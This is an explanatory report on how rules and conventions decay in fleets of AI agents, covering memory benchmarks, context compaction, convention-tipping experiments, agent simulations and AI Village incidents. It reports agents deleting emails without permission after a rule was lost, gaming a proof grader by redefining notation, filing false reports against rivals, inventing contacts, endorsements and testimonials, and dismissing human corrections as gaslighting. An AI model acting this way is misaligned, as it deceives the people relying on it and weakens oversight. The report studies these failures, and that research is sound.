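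Even a strong model with the full history has trouble with facts it must derive from that history. In longer, 200-session timelines, GPT-6 Luna identified the current version of a detail 83% of the time after 30 versions, but counted the versions correctly only 6% of the time. An agent that needs to know whether its copy of a rule is current would do better with an explicit version number, like the one in the signed records that Li and colleagues propose.

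### Why the decline is hard to see

As competing facts accumulated, agents using Naive RAG rarely said they didn't know. Instead, they increasingly gave someone else's value in an answer that looked normal. They were instructed to reply with only a name or number, which discourages admitting ignorance, so agents in other settings may admit it more often.

It can be hard to tell the state of an agent's memory from its answers. A notebook kept by GPT-4o mini recorded VelvetEssence as a store. By session 12 the agent was naming MoonAura, a neighbour's brand, even though the original note was still there. After session 24 a single update deleted 86 notes and left five. For two checkpoints the agent said it had no information, and then it began naming brands that a colleague and a former roommate liked. Someone who saw only the answers might have thought the memory was recovering.

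Direct questions also make memory look better than it is. The researchers rewrote their questions as tasks, so that "Who is my current nutritionist?" became a request to draft an email to the nutritionist. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios they tested. Most failed drafts looked complete but left out the name, used a placeholder or named the wrong person. Only a minority of the failed replies asked the user for the missing detail. An operator who checks a fleet by asking agents to recite the rules may therefore overestimate the agents' memory.

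### Losing rules when agents condense their history

AgingBench tests facts, while other experiments test whether rules survive when an agent condenses its history. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) repeatedly condensed 20 real agent configurations from public code repositories, aiming to halve the text each round. They used the same prompt as the coding agent Claude Code. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the condensing, 53% of safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. The steep fall is clearer than the exact rate, because the main comparison puts survival after one round at 45% to 53% for four models, but the paper's discussion of limitations gives 19% to 42%.

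Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found even lower survival. They inserted rules such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" into conversations of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% were still present after condensing. By contrast, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' instructions survived. Those instructions were part of the work, whereas the inserted rules had little to do with the surrounding conversations. Most of the models that Wang and colleagues used for condensing were also small or open-weight.

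Salle and colleagues also ran newer models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Part of the rise between the first and tenth summaries may reflect which models were still writing summaries by the tenth, because the GPT models summarized most often and also omitted more rules.

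Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent behaves differently when its summary omits a rule. The agent was to suggest emails for deletion but not act until told to. It deleted emails without permission in none of 100 sessions before its context was condensed, and in 30 of 100 afterwards. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 of the later sessions, and the agent broke it in 28 of these (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%). Chen similarly found violations in 38% of episodes where the summary had dropped the rule and in none where it had kept it. In a further test with one model, GLM-5.1, removing the rule from a summary produced violations in 60% of episodes, and putting it back reduced them to zero. This is good evidence that losing the rule from the summary causes the violations, at least for simple prohibitions.

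Violations after condensing may not all have this cause. When agents cheated in Salle and colleagues' programming tasks, they had started before the first summary. The researchers suggest that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to write it down, in which case the cheating would explain why the summary omits the rule.

Summaries lose rules about how to work more often than descriptions of what to build. In the real coding sessions, they dropped 6% of feature requirements but 36% of instructions about process and 37% of instructions to leave something alone. An agent can often work out what it is building by looking at its files, but the files rarely show that it was supposed to ask before changing them. Task scores may not reveal the loss either, since more frequent summarizing made no measurable difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

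Chen found a related difference between local rules and general safety norms. Condensing raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as which channel to use for status reports, by 50 percentage points. It raised violations of rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Most rules that a fleet agrees on for itself are arbitrary.

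The model that writes the summary matters a great deal, as it does in AgingBench. Chen had three models write summaries for one another. With summaries by GLM-5.1, violation rates stayed between 7% and 13% whichever model acted on them. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ranged from 33% to 93%. The acting model matters too, since DeepSeek broke the rule 93% of the time when given DeepSeek's summaries and Claude 33%, although Chen concludes that only the summariser drives the failures. Each pairing had only 15 episodes, but an operator who switches to a cheaper summarising model could change how well every agent in the fleet follows its rules.

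The obvious remedy is to keep rules out of the summary and add them back word for word. Chen's version eliminated violations in the main test with about 47 extra tokens. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort items by type and preserve the rules exactly, which kept 96% of the rules over five rounds. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect rules in a separate list, which retained more than 90% of them.

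All three methods depend on first recognising a rule. An ordinary classifier recognised only 62% of rules phrased as facts, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". Zerhoudi and colleagues raised this to 90% by asking whether removing the statement could make some action unsafe. Wang and colleagues' list draws only on the user's messages, so it would miss an agreement that agents had reached among themselves.

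### From one agent's memory to a group's conventions

These experiments measured whether one agent's memory held a fact or a rule, and sometimes whether that agent acted on it. None of them gave a group of agents an agreement and then checked whether it still held after the agents condensed their histories or changed models, so applying their results to coordination drift requires further assumptions.

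Suppose ten agents have agreed to claim tasks by posting in a chat, as in illustration (b), and each has its own Consolidating memory maintained by Haiku 4.5. If the agreement is retained as well as an average fact in AgingBench, about seven agents still have it in memory at session 50. If Haiku 5.5 takes over the memories at session 30, at most two or three still have it. (The loss of 0.64 applies to facts that were in memory at session 8, which were at least 70% of the total, so no more than 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.64 = 0.25 remain.) The convention would therefore clear the 60% threshold in that illustration and keep going only if the model is not replaced.

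But an agent that has forgotten the agreement, unlike one that insists on another method, will probably claim tasks in the chat if it sees its colleagues doing so, much as Thomas keeps going north for firewood in Lewis's example. Its colleagues' example would not help it follow the ban on outside email in the same way.

Facts are also an imperfect stand-in for conventions. The user in AgingBench states each fact once, while agents mention a convention whenever they use it, and Wang and colleagues found that repetition helps a rule survive condensing, up to a point. The tests therefore probably overstate the loss of everyday conventions. They are a better guide to the loss of rules for rare occasions, such as who takes over when an agent fails or who must approve deleting shared data.

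The calculation also assumes that the agents' memories are independent, although similar agents tend to make the same errors. If the operator replaces the model behind all ten agents on the same day, they will tend to either all keep an agreement or all lose it.

Interference and revision could harm a group even if no agent forgets anything. An agent that works with several teams might apply one team's naming scheme to another's files. After an agreement has changed several times, some agents may confidently follow an old version. This is arguably worse than forgetting, because an agent that knows it has forgotten the agreement can ask about it.

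Zerhoudi and colleagues came closest to studying a division of labour when they split agents' instructions into parts. When they split by length, 93% of the configurations had at least one part that lacked a rule applying to it. Splitting by topic reduced this to 40%, and copying each rule into every part it applied to eliminated the problem. They expect the same losses when a planning agent summarises its instructions before delegating, but they didn't test this with working agents. Such a test would need records of both what the planner sent and what each worker received. Hafez and colleagues could not check for such losses because their logs held only one copy of each message.

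If the inference holds, drift should appear first in local rules that agents seldom use and can't see others following. The finished work might look normal until a situation arises that a forgotten rule was meant to cover.

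## Experiments with whole populations of agents

A convention can fail even if no agent forgets it. Researchers use the naming game to study how groups form and abandon conventions. In this game, agents score points by choosing the same word as a partner.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the game with groups of 24 agents, all using the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. An agent sees only its own last five games, and its prompt doesn't mention that it belongs to a group. The whole group still settled on one letter with each of the four models tested. Three of the models did so within about 15 rounds, and larger groups of up to 200 agents needed a similar number.

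Some letters won more often than others, and testing a single agent would not have revealed which. Given only Q and M, agents with no history chose them about equally often, yet groups of the same agents favoured one. The preference came from how the model reacted to past games. After two failed games in which it had played M and then Q, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Asymmetries like this add up as agents meet partners who have already played more games.

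### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

To test how firmly a group holds a convention, Ashery and colleagues started with a group in full agreement and added committed agents, which always use the other letter. In similar experiments with people, groups switch conventions when about 25% of their members are committed to an alternative. As little as 2% was enough for Llama 3 70B (one agent in a group of 48), while Llama 2 70B needed as much as 67%. Groups of Llama 3.1 70B gave up the less favoured letter without any committed agents.

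*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) later tested more models. Two models tipped when 20% of the agents were committed, and five needed 30% or more. Two others did not tip at any share tested, and two more never formed a convention. In one run with 24 agents, six committed agents converted the whole group in 162 interactions.

The threshold depends on both the model and the two competing conventions, so an operator can't look up a safe number of stubborn agents. In a fleet of ten, a 20% threshold is two stubborn agents and a 67% threshold is seven.

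### Replacing members one at a time

An operator who gradually upgrades a fleet also introduces a minority of new agents, but most newcomers change their choices more readily than the committed agents in these tests, which the researchers programmed never to change. Llama 3.1 agents switched letters 97% of the time after failing to match their partner in their first game. A newcomer like that would probably adopt the group's convention within a game or two. The operator could then replace every member in turn without losing the convention, provided each newcomer had time to adapt before the next one arrived.

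A stronger model may be less likely to adopt a group's existing convention. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) reports that in naming games that mixed models of different strength, across seven model families, the stronger model's convention took over. It attributes this to language models' tendency to repeat whatever the majority of their memory contains, which larger models do more consistently. Since upgrades usually bring in stronger models, a few newcomers may have more influence than their number suggests.

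If that explanation is right, it matters a great deal whether the new model inherits the old one's memory. A stronger model that inherits a memory full of the old convention should keep to it more firmly than its predecessor did. A model with an empty memory has only its own preferences until it has seen what the others do. These predictions are inferences, and memory does not always preserve a convention. In the Llama 3.1 groups that abandoned their letter, the agents' memories contained only successful games with it. The new model may also rewrite the memory it inherits, as happened in AgingBench.

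Which agents the operator replaces first probably matters. Ashery and colleagues paired agents at random, but many fleets have a coordinator that talks to every other agent. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) examines the effect of position by placing committed agents at the best-connected points of a network, the least-connected points, or random points. Until there is evidence from working fleets, it seems prudent to replace a coordinator late, once the new model has picked up the group's habits in a less central position.

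### The same models in separate and mixed worlds

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) places ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days, giving them more to do than agents in a naming game, whose only task is to agree. The town has more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, and the agents have roles such as engineer or conflict mediator. They keep diaries, trade credits and vote on proposals, and an agent dies if its energy runs out. The rules against theft, violence and arson appear in the town's constitution, the agents' prompts and the tool descriptions.

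The researchers ran five worlds with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Four worlds each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Voting | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate number of votes, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
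| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead within four days) | A few proposals before the collapse | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | No votes | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | More votes than any other world, only about half in favour | 15 |

The researchers work for Emergence AI, a company that sells agent systems. They ran each configuration several times, and their figures come from one representative run per world. They report that the broad outcome was the same in every run, although the numbers varied.

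Claude's world had no crimes, but it had the most verifiable lies. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits, claiming to have none, when the town's ledger showed that it had some. A group of agents can follow every explicit rule and still spread false information that its members rely on.

The mixed world had a different kind of false record. Its agents voted to create a new member called Lux, and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors spent several days preparing for the arrival, with a welcome protocol and a published letter. They relied on a false record, much as the agents in the AI Village trusted an empty file.

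Akkil and colleagues were most interested in whether a model behaves differently alongside other models. They compared how often each model's agents punched someone, stole credits or set fire to a building.

| Model | Agents in the mixed world | Crimes as a share of actions, own world | Crimes as a share of actions, mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
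| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 | 0% | 0.04% |

They call the pattern "normative drift", meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it. They think law-abiding neighbours restrained Grok and exposure to crime slightly corrupted Claude.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The only large change is Grok's, and the paper's appendix lists its version as "grok-4-1-fast-non-reasoning" in Grok's own world but "grok-4-1-fast" in the mixed one. If those labels are accurate, the improvement may be due to the version rather than the neighbours. Claude's increase consists of three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by the same agent.

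Differences between agents on the same model were also larger than the change for Gemini. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed world's 237 crimes, at 7.8% and 3.1% of their actions. The third, Anchor, committed crimes in 0.6% of its actions, even though its role description included instructions to provoke conflict and listed physical confrontation as a means. Something in each agent's role or history evidently mattered a lot. The prompt also gave agents a reason to be violent, because it listed punching among the ways to regain "influence", although it also labeled violence a crime.

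In this experiment, Gemini had the highest crime rate in both settings and Claude the lowest. Agents may well pick up norms from their neighbours, but this result is better evidence that models keep much of their characteristic behaviour alongside other models. An operator who adds a second model to a fleet should at least expect the two to differ in how they treat the same rules.

The prohibitions came from the researchers, and some agents broke them early on, so much of the crime was non-compliance rather than coordination drift. The articles that agents added to the constitution by vote are much closer to an agreement within a group. Akkil and colleagues counted these articles but did not measure whether the agents obeyed them. The researchers have released the logs, so someone could check whether the agents in Claude's world obeyed its 32 articles until the end.

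### What later agents inherit

Agents in Emergence World could live through the whole run. In *TerraLingua* (2026), every agent dies within 100 steps but the population can last 3,000, so a practice survives only if agents pass it on to successors who never met its founders.

Each run started with 20 agents on a grid, where they looked for food, shared or stole energy, and reproduced. They could also leave written notes, which could outlast them. Some notes listed food locations, others assigned agents to different quadrants to avoid crowding, and a few set rules for everyone. To test the notes' effect, the researchers compared five runs of normal populations with five in which agents could write notes but not read any.

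The populations without readable notes survived longer, averaging 2,251 steps compared with 1,671. The researchers suggest this was because the agents had less to process. But these populations also showed the least collective memory and division of labour of all eight conditions, and split into the most communities. Shared records helped agents organise but did not help them survive, so an operator who checked only whether a fleet kept running would miss the difference in organisation.

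Without readable notes, agents still proposed norms by talking to each other. A language model that annotated the logs found more norms per community in this condition than in any other. The researchers think the count was high because norms didn't last and agents had to establish them again. This is plausible, but they did not track how long each norm lasted.

A longer private memory was no substitute for shared notes. When agents could see their last 20 steps instead of just one, and could still read notes, populations lasted only 755 steps and each agent wrote about half as many notes.

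Even readable notes had a limited reach. On average, 41% of the agents in a note's own community read it, but only 6% of those outside did, so a rule could be well established in one group and unknown in another. Later agents could also use notes to challenge a rule. In one run, agents wrote notes ordering all agents to report to a command hub. Notes calling for independence soon appeared, along with one threatening to destroy anyone who collaborated without permission. The notes prolonged the dispute and did not settle which rule was in force.

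A post has little lasting effect on other agents if they don't retain it. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 23 days of posts and comments from 47,379 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers also inspected the software of one typical agent. It wakes every 30 minutes to four hours, reads the feed, posts or comments, and then discards what it read unless it has deliberately saved it to long-term memory. Dube and colleagues argue that most of what earlier studies described as Moltbook agents learning from one another is a brief reaction to what they have just read.

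Their inspection suggests another reason why agents may behave alike. Each time the agent wakes, it fetches instructions from a central Moltbook file, which include "upvote generously". Thousands of agents that follow the same file can appear to share a convention even if none of them is responding to what the others do. If someone edited the file, behaviour that depended on it would change everywhere within hours, while a real convention might continue.

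The researchers inspected only one agent's setup, though most Moltbook agents use the same framework. They also cite a separate finding that about 55% of the agents showed signs of human influence. They predict that agents would start to learn from one another if the software saved the feed to memory, but they haven't tested this.

### A practice that spread in 27 minutes

A library that agents consult can spread a bad practice quickly. In the AI research newsletter *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematics problems. All the agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro with a system prompt that forbade cheating. They could post on a public message board and send private messages. Whenever an automatic grader accepted a proof, the system published it in a library that every agent could read.

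The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then one of them fooled the grader by redefining the notation in a problem so that the proof became trivial. The library published the result, and other agents copied the method. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

Only 14% of the agents cheated. Nine per cent used the exploit readily, and 5% held back at first but then joined in. Another 24% refused and protested, while 62% never noticed the exploit. In a naming game, a minority of 14% would usually have failed to spread a new word, because an agent gains nothing from the word until its partners use it too. Cheating worked without anyone's cooperation. Agents also had a reason to cheat early, because a solved problem disappeared from the list and honest agents lost whatever work they had put into it.

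Some of the agents that joined in had concluded that the ban was a bluff, since fake proofs were passing the grader and appearing in the library. The grader was supposed to keep fake proofs out, but once it accepted one, it effectively marked the trick as approved for every other agent.

The agents that objected outnumbered those that cheated but couldn't stop them. They posted warnings and filed bug reports, and one announced a boycott, but nobody monitored the feedback channel during the run, and agents had no way to dispute a proof or remove it from the library.

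This single run lasted under an hour and a half, so it can't show whether such a practice would persist for weeks. But someone who reviewed the library once a day would have found all 71 problems marked as solved, so an operator may have little time to intervene.

### When agents enforce the rules themselves

In the simulations in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, July 2026), agents can report one another for breaking the rules, and a report can lead to the reported agent's removal. DeepMind's objectors lacked this kind of power. The agents compete to market products on social media, win users for a chatbot service, or catch fish from a shared lake. Each run lasts 15 rounds.

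Half of the agents in each run were good and half were bad. The researchers made the bad agents either by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, or by prompting it to win at all costs. Some versions of the prompt also included hints or instructions to misuse the reports.

Under the simplest mechanism, any report removes its target immediately. In the social media and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned bad agents used false reports to remove competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same agents mostly reported real offenders. An agent that takes too many fish harms everyone on the lake, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting it. When agents were instead prompted to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

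Ye and Steinhardt then compared five mechanisms. The scores below measure how well each one singles out rule-breakers, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random. A mechanism that scores 2 removes, on average, about twice the share of rule-breakers that random removal would when both remove the same share of innocent agents. The first three columns of scores are for the fine-tuned bad agents, and the last is each mechanism's worst score across all types of bad agent and all simulations.

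| Mechanism | What a report does | Social media | Chatbots | Fishing | Worst of 12 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | A small model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | As Checked, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | Counts according to the reporter's record; enough weight triggers a check | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
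| EscRepVote | As RepVote, but each false report costs more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

Backfire scored highest in several settings where the researchers had told bad agents to abuse the reports, because the abuse soon got those agents removed. But it removed good agents that made an honest mistake, and it did worse than chance against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot simulation. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings.

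RepVote gives each agent a reputation of (2 + v) / (3 + v + f), where v is the number of its reports that checks confirmed and f is the number they rejected. Every agent starts at 2/3. A bad agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. EscRepVote prevents this by replacing f with k × (1 + 2 + … + f), so that the tenth false report adds ten times as much to the denominator as the first.

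Illustration (c) shows the effect on an agent that files equal numbers of true and false reports, with k set to 3.

| Reports of each kind | RepVote | Fixed penalty (each false report counts three times) | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

The same formula would cause trouble in a fleet that runs for months, because honest agents make mistakes too. If a careful agent is right in 90% of its reports, its reputation under EscRepVote is 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, so it would end up with almost no influence. Under RepVote, its reputation would stay near 0.9. Fifteen rounds are too few for this to become a problem. To use escalating penalties over a long period, an operator would have to let old mistakes expire.

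The simulated agents are also rivals with separate goals, whereas agents in a fleet work for the same operator. Fleet agents should therefore have less reason to make false reports, unless the operator ranks them against one another or gives more work to those with the best scores. The fishing results suggest that peer reports are most reliable when the violation hurts the agent that reports it. A broken convention, such as two agents editing the same file, usually does hurt the reporting agent, but a violation of a rule that protects someone outside the group does so less often.

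### Using simulated populations to plan a change

*Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) calls social simulations with language models "an emerging but still unreliable methodology", because the agents behave inconsistently and show biases. That warning mainly concerns simulations in which models stand in for people. An operator wants to know how models behave, and can run the simulation with the same agents they plan to deploy. The simulation still has to imitate the work, including its deadlines, its tools and the consequences of mistakes, and a game about letters leaves most of that out.

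Published thresholds and crime rates also go out of date as models change. Ashery and colleagues found very different tipping points for three successive versions of Llama, and Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models rather than each company's best. The methods stay useful for longer. Before an upgrade, an operator could copy the fleet's harness and memory files into a test environment, confirm that the agents follow a convention, and then replace them in the planned order. The operator would need many runs, because a single one may be atypical, and would need to include some without replacements to measure how much the convention changes on its own.

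Such a rehearsal could reveal that a convention fails after the third replacement, or that it survives only if the new model inherits the old memory. It would reveal less about rules for rare events unless the operator staged those events. Akkil and colleagues hope that short runs could also predict longer ones, since their worlds had visibly diverged within a week. That is still a hypothesis, because there were only five worlds, with one published run of each. The worlds also had no managers who changed the rules partway through and no customers who depended on the old rules.

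## Memory and shared beliefs in the AI Village

The AI Village has run far longer than any of these simulations, and its agents deal with real websites and people. AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks what AI systems can do, has run it every weekday since 1 April 2025. (Its dataset counts 2 April as day 1.) The Village started with four agents working two hours a day. A little over a year later, according to Kozobarich, it had 27 agents working eight hours a day.

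Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, an email account and a GitHub account. The agents talk in a group chat, which the staff usually split into two rooms, one for the most capable model from each leading developer and one for the rest. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that the staff usually set a new goal each Monday, such as organising an event or starting a blog, and send one to four further messages during the week. Agents keep their memories when the goal changes and rarely leave, so a belief they form during one project can affect their work months later.

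### The memory routine

An agent's memory is a text that the agent writes for itself and sees in full in every prompt. The harness encourages the agent to consolidate its memory after about 40 actions. At each consolidation, the agent writes a note, the harness adds it to the end of the text, and a new session starts. When the text grows too long, the agent rewrites all of it. The staff ask agents to keep as much as they can and don't allow extremely short rewrites, which could erase most of a memory.

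An agent can therefore lose information either by leaving it out of a note or by cutting it in a rewrite. If the agent later realises something is missing, it can use a search tool to ask a question about a range of dates. Another model then reads the full chat transcript for that period and answers. The transcript records what agents told each other, which isn't always what they did on their computers.

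### A contact list that never existed

In May and June 2025, the agents were planning an event in San Francisco to celebrate *Resonance*, an interactive story they had written. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with a name that matched o3's description, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".

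All four agents spent four days trying to recover the contents of a list that had never existed, even though several people in the chat, which was then open to viewers, kept telling them it wasn't real. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. The agents finally accepted that the list had never existed.

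Tekofsky estimates in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, which fits four days at two hours a day. Tekofsky attributes the spread of the belief to sycophantic agreement, agents' tendency to go along with what another agent asserts.

Memory then helped to preserve the belief. The agents also held a related belief, that their sign-up form had received responses which were then lost. On 13 June an administrator told them that this was false too, and that "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory", as quoted in AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). The same timeline has the agents referring to the list on 3 June. A model wrote that part of the timeline, but if the date is right, some version of the belief lasted at least ten days, much longer than the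 four-day search.

The agents easily forgot other information. Gemini 2.5 Pro made artwork for the story and emailed one image to all the agents, who ignored it, and then Gemini forgot about the art too. AI Digest does not know why the group remembered one item and forgot the other. One reason may be that agents who share a belief keep reminding each other of it.

Illustration (d) shows how much reminders can help. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of dropping an item each time it consolidates its memory. If no other agent knows the item, the chance that it lasts through five consolidations is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose four agents know the item and consolidate at the same time, and any agent that still remembers it mentions it in chat, which restores it to the others. The group loses the item only if all four drop it in the same round, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The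 item then has about a 72% chance of surviving five rounds.

This works equally well for true and false items. It also means that persuading three of the four agents is not enough, because the fourth can bring the belief back. The illustration leaves out why an agent mentions something. The agents probably mentioned a missing list more often than finished artwork, because every failed search gave them something new to report.

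Tekofsky suggests in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that such inventions can start as placeholder data. When o3 got stuck, it often made up plausible details, such as a name and password for a Twitter account it had failed to create. After its memory was compressed, it could forget that the data was fake. None of the other agents had this habit. AI Digest removed o3 from the Village after the model had repeatedly spread false information for months. By early 2026, its successor GPT-5.2 had not shown the same problem.

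### A correction the agents rejected

Kozobarich describes an incident that sounds similar but ends differently. The agents hallucinated a document and searched for it for a day. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this as gaslighting. An instance of Claude Opus 4.5 later wrote a history of the Village that described this as a formative moment, in which the agents trusted their collective experience over what people in authority told them.

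This may be the contact list. Both stories involve an imaginary document, a group search and human denials, but the search for the list lasted four days and ended with the agents agreeing that the humans were right. Kozobarich gives neither a date nor the document's name. Other incidents could also fit, since agents have accused the staff of gaslighting them more than once.

If this is the same event, the history gives the opposite ending. Opus 4.5 joined the Village in November 2025, five months after the search, so it could only have learned about the list from records or other agents. A newcomer that relied on its account would conclude that the group had been right to distrust the staff.

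### How a rejection became an endorsement

Unlike the contact list, the agents' claims about the charity Heifer International began with a true fact. In October 2025 the Village's goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool that checks which benefits a person is eligible for, and the Claude agents emailed charities to promote it. Tekofsky found that only Heifer answered. Two of its representatives replied, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined.

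Opus 4.1 understood its rejection correctly, but Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal showed that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool, and it told the other agents so. The claims below come from Tekofsky's and Kozobarich's accounts and are listed roughly from mildest to most extreme, which may not be the order in which agents made them.

| Agent | Claim about Heifer |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, to the other agents | It declined the tool but "validated" it, which is "social proof" |
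| Sonnet 4.5, to charities | It found the tool valuable and tested its loading speed (o3 had run that test) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | It saw potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | It has fully adopted the tool, and at least one other charity is joining |
| Opus 4.1 | It has validated the tool and is deploying it globally |
| Agents late in the campaign | Its teams use the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, which cuts manual screening time by 90% |

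According to Kozobarich, the supposed validation went into memory as an essential element of all future outreach, so each new email started from a false premise. Forgetting alone does not explain the error, because Opus 4.1's memory contained both its own rejection letter and Sonnet's claim of social proof, and both were in its prompt whenever it wrote an email. This resembles the use errors that Zhu and colleagues found in AgingBench.

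Shared memory only partly explains why the agents made things up. In the next campaign, in November, they promoted a word puzzle to games journalists and podcast hosts, and no colleague had supplied a false claim to build on. Most of the Claude agents wrote accurate emails at first, but after five to ten emails they still started to invent things, including testimonials from teachers. Shared memory does explain why several agents made up stories about the same charity, since they would probably have made up different stories without it.

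The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns, but they had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen arrived. The staff later told agents not to send unsolicited email and began to review their requests to contact people. These measures can stop a false claim from leaving the Village, but they don't remove it from the agents' memories.

### Why written archives did not help

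The agents know their memories are unreliable, so they have written many handoff notes, onboarding guides, histories and lists of lessons learned. Kozobarich found that they seldom went back to these documents, even to show newcomers the guides, and that they rediscovered lessons already on the lists. The search tool did little to change this.

A searchable archive helps only an agent that suspects it needs to search. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that forgets it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. It has no reason to look up the account, just as an agent that is certain of something false has no reason to look for a correction. Agents sometimes recover forgotten information when another agent mentions it or when they come across their own project files, but an account that only one agent uses is unlikely to come up.

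Searching might not have helped with the contact list either. The search tool reads the chat, so a model asked about the list would have found many messages in which o3 and the others treated it as real, along with the human denials.

Archives can also preserve mistakes. By February 2026 the agents had written a handbook of about 16,500 lines. Whoever created a GitHub repository could turn on GitHub Pages, a service that publishes a website from the repository. But a machine-written history from AI Digest reports that many agents believed only administrators could do this. The mistake had its own glossary entry and also appeared in the guide to handling crises. After an administrator pointed it out, Claude Opus 4.6 spent several hours correcting it in 18 handbook files.

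Still, the handbook made this error easier to correct than the beliefs about Heifer, because one agent could find and edit every affected file. An agent normally cannot search or edit another agent's memory, so it has to persuade the other agent to write a correction.

Agents may also be looking at different copies of a record they think they share. In November 2025 the Village's agents spent nine days on a broken workflow in a code repository. AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), another machine-written summary, traces part of the trouble to o3, which had been editing a file in a duplicate folder, so its changes never reached the real repository. The agents noticed that their files and histories differed and concluded that they lived in "divergent realities". A more ordinary explanation is that each computer had its own copy of the repository, and such copies differ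 until someone synchronises them.

### When agents give up true memories

More suspicion would not fully solve the problem, because agents also abandon correct memories. *The Best Lack All Conviction* (Davis, 2025) describes an example from 27 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 answered a comment that Davis had left on its blog and reported this in the chat. Sonnet 4.5 confused itself with Opus, looked for the comment on its own blog, and found nothing. It then announced that this was the day's fourth case of an agent reporting work that had never happened.

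Within minutes, Opus listed the matter as a possible hallucination of its own. It realised that the comment would have been on its own blog rather than Sonnet's and went to check, but it misread the website's interface and concluded that it had never replied. It then posted another reply and published an essay about its supposed hallucination. The error lasted about an hour, until a reader pointed out that the original reply was there. A general warning about false memories had made a mistaken report more believable.

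In August 2026 an interpretation spread in much the same way. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by the observer floomf2653, reconstructs the case from time-stamped recordings. Claude Opus 4.6 had borrowed play money on a prediction market and, on the morning of 6 August, was considering selling its positions to repay the loan. That afternoon someone broke into its account. GLM-5.2, whose task was to look after the agents' well-being, then told the group that several people urging repayment were running a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later, Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory from ignoring all spam to ignoring all pressure from the "loan campaign". By the next day, it was refusing to repay the loan even if someone gave it the money.

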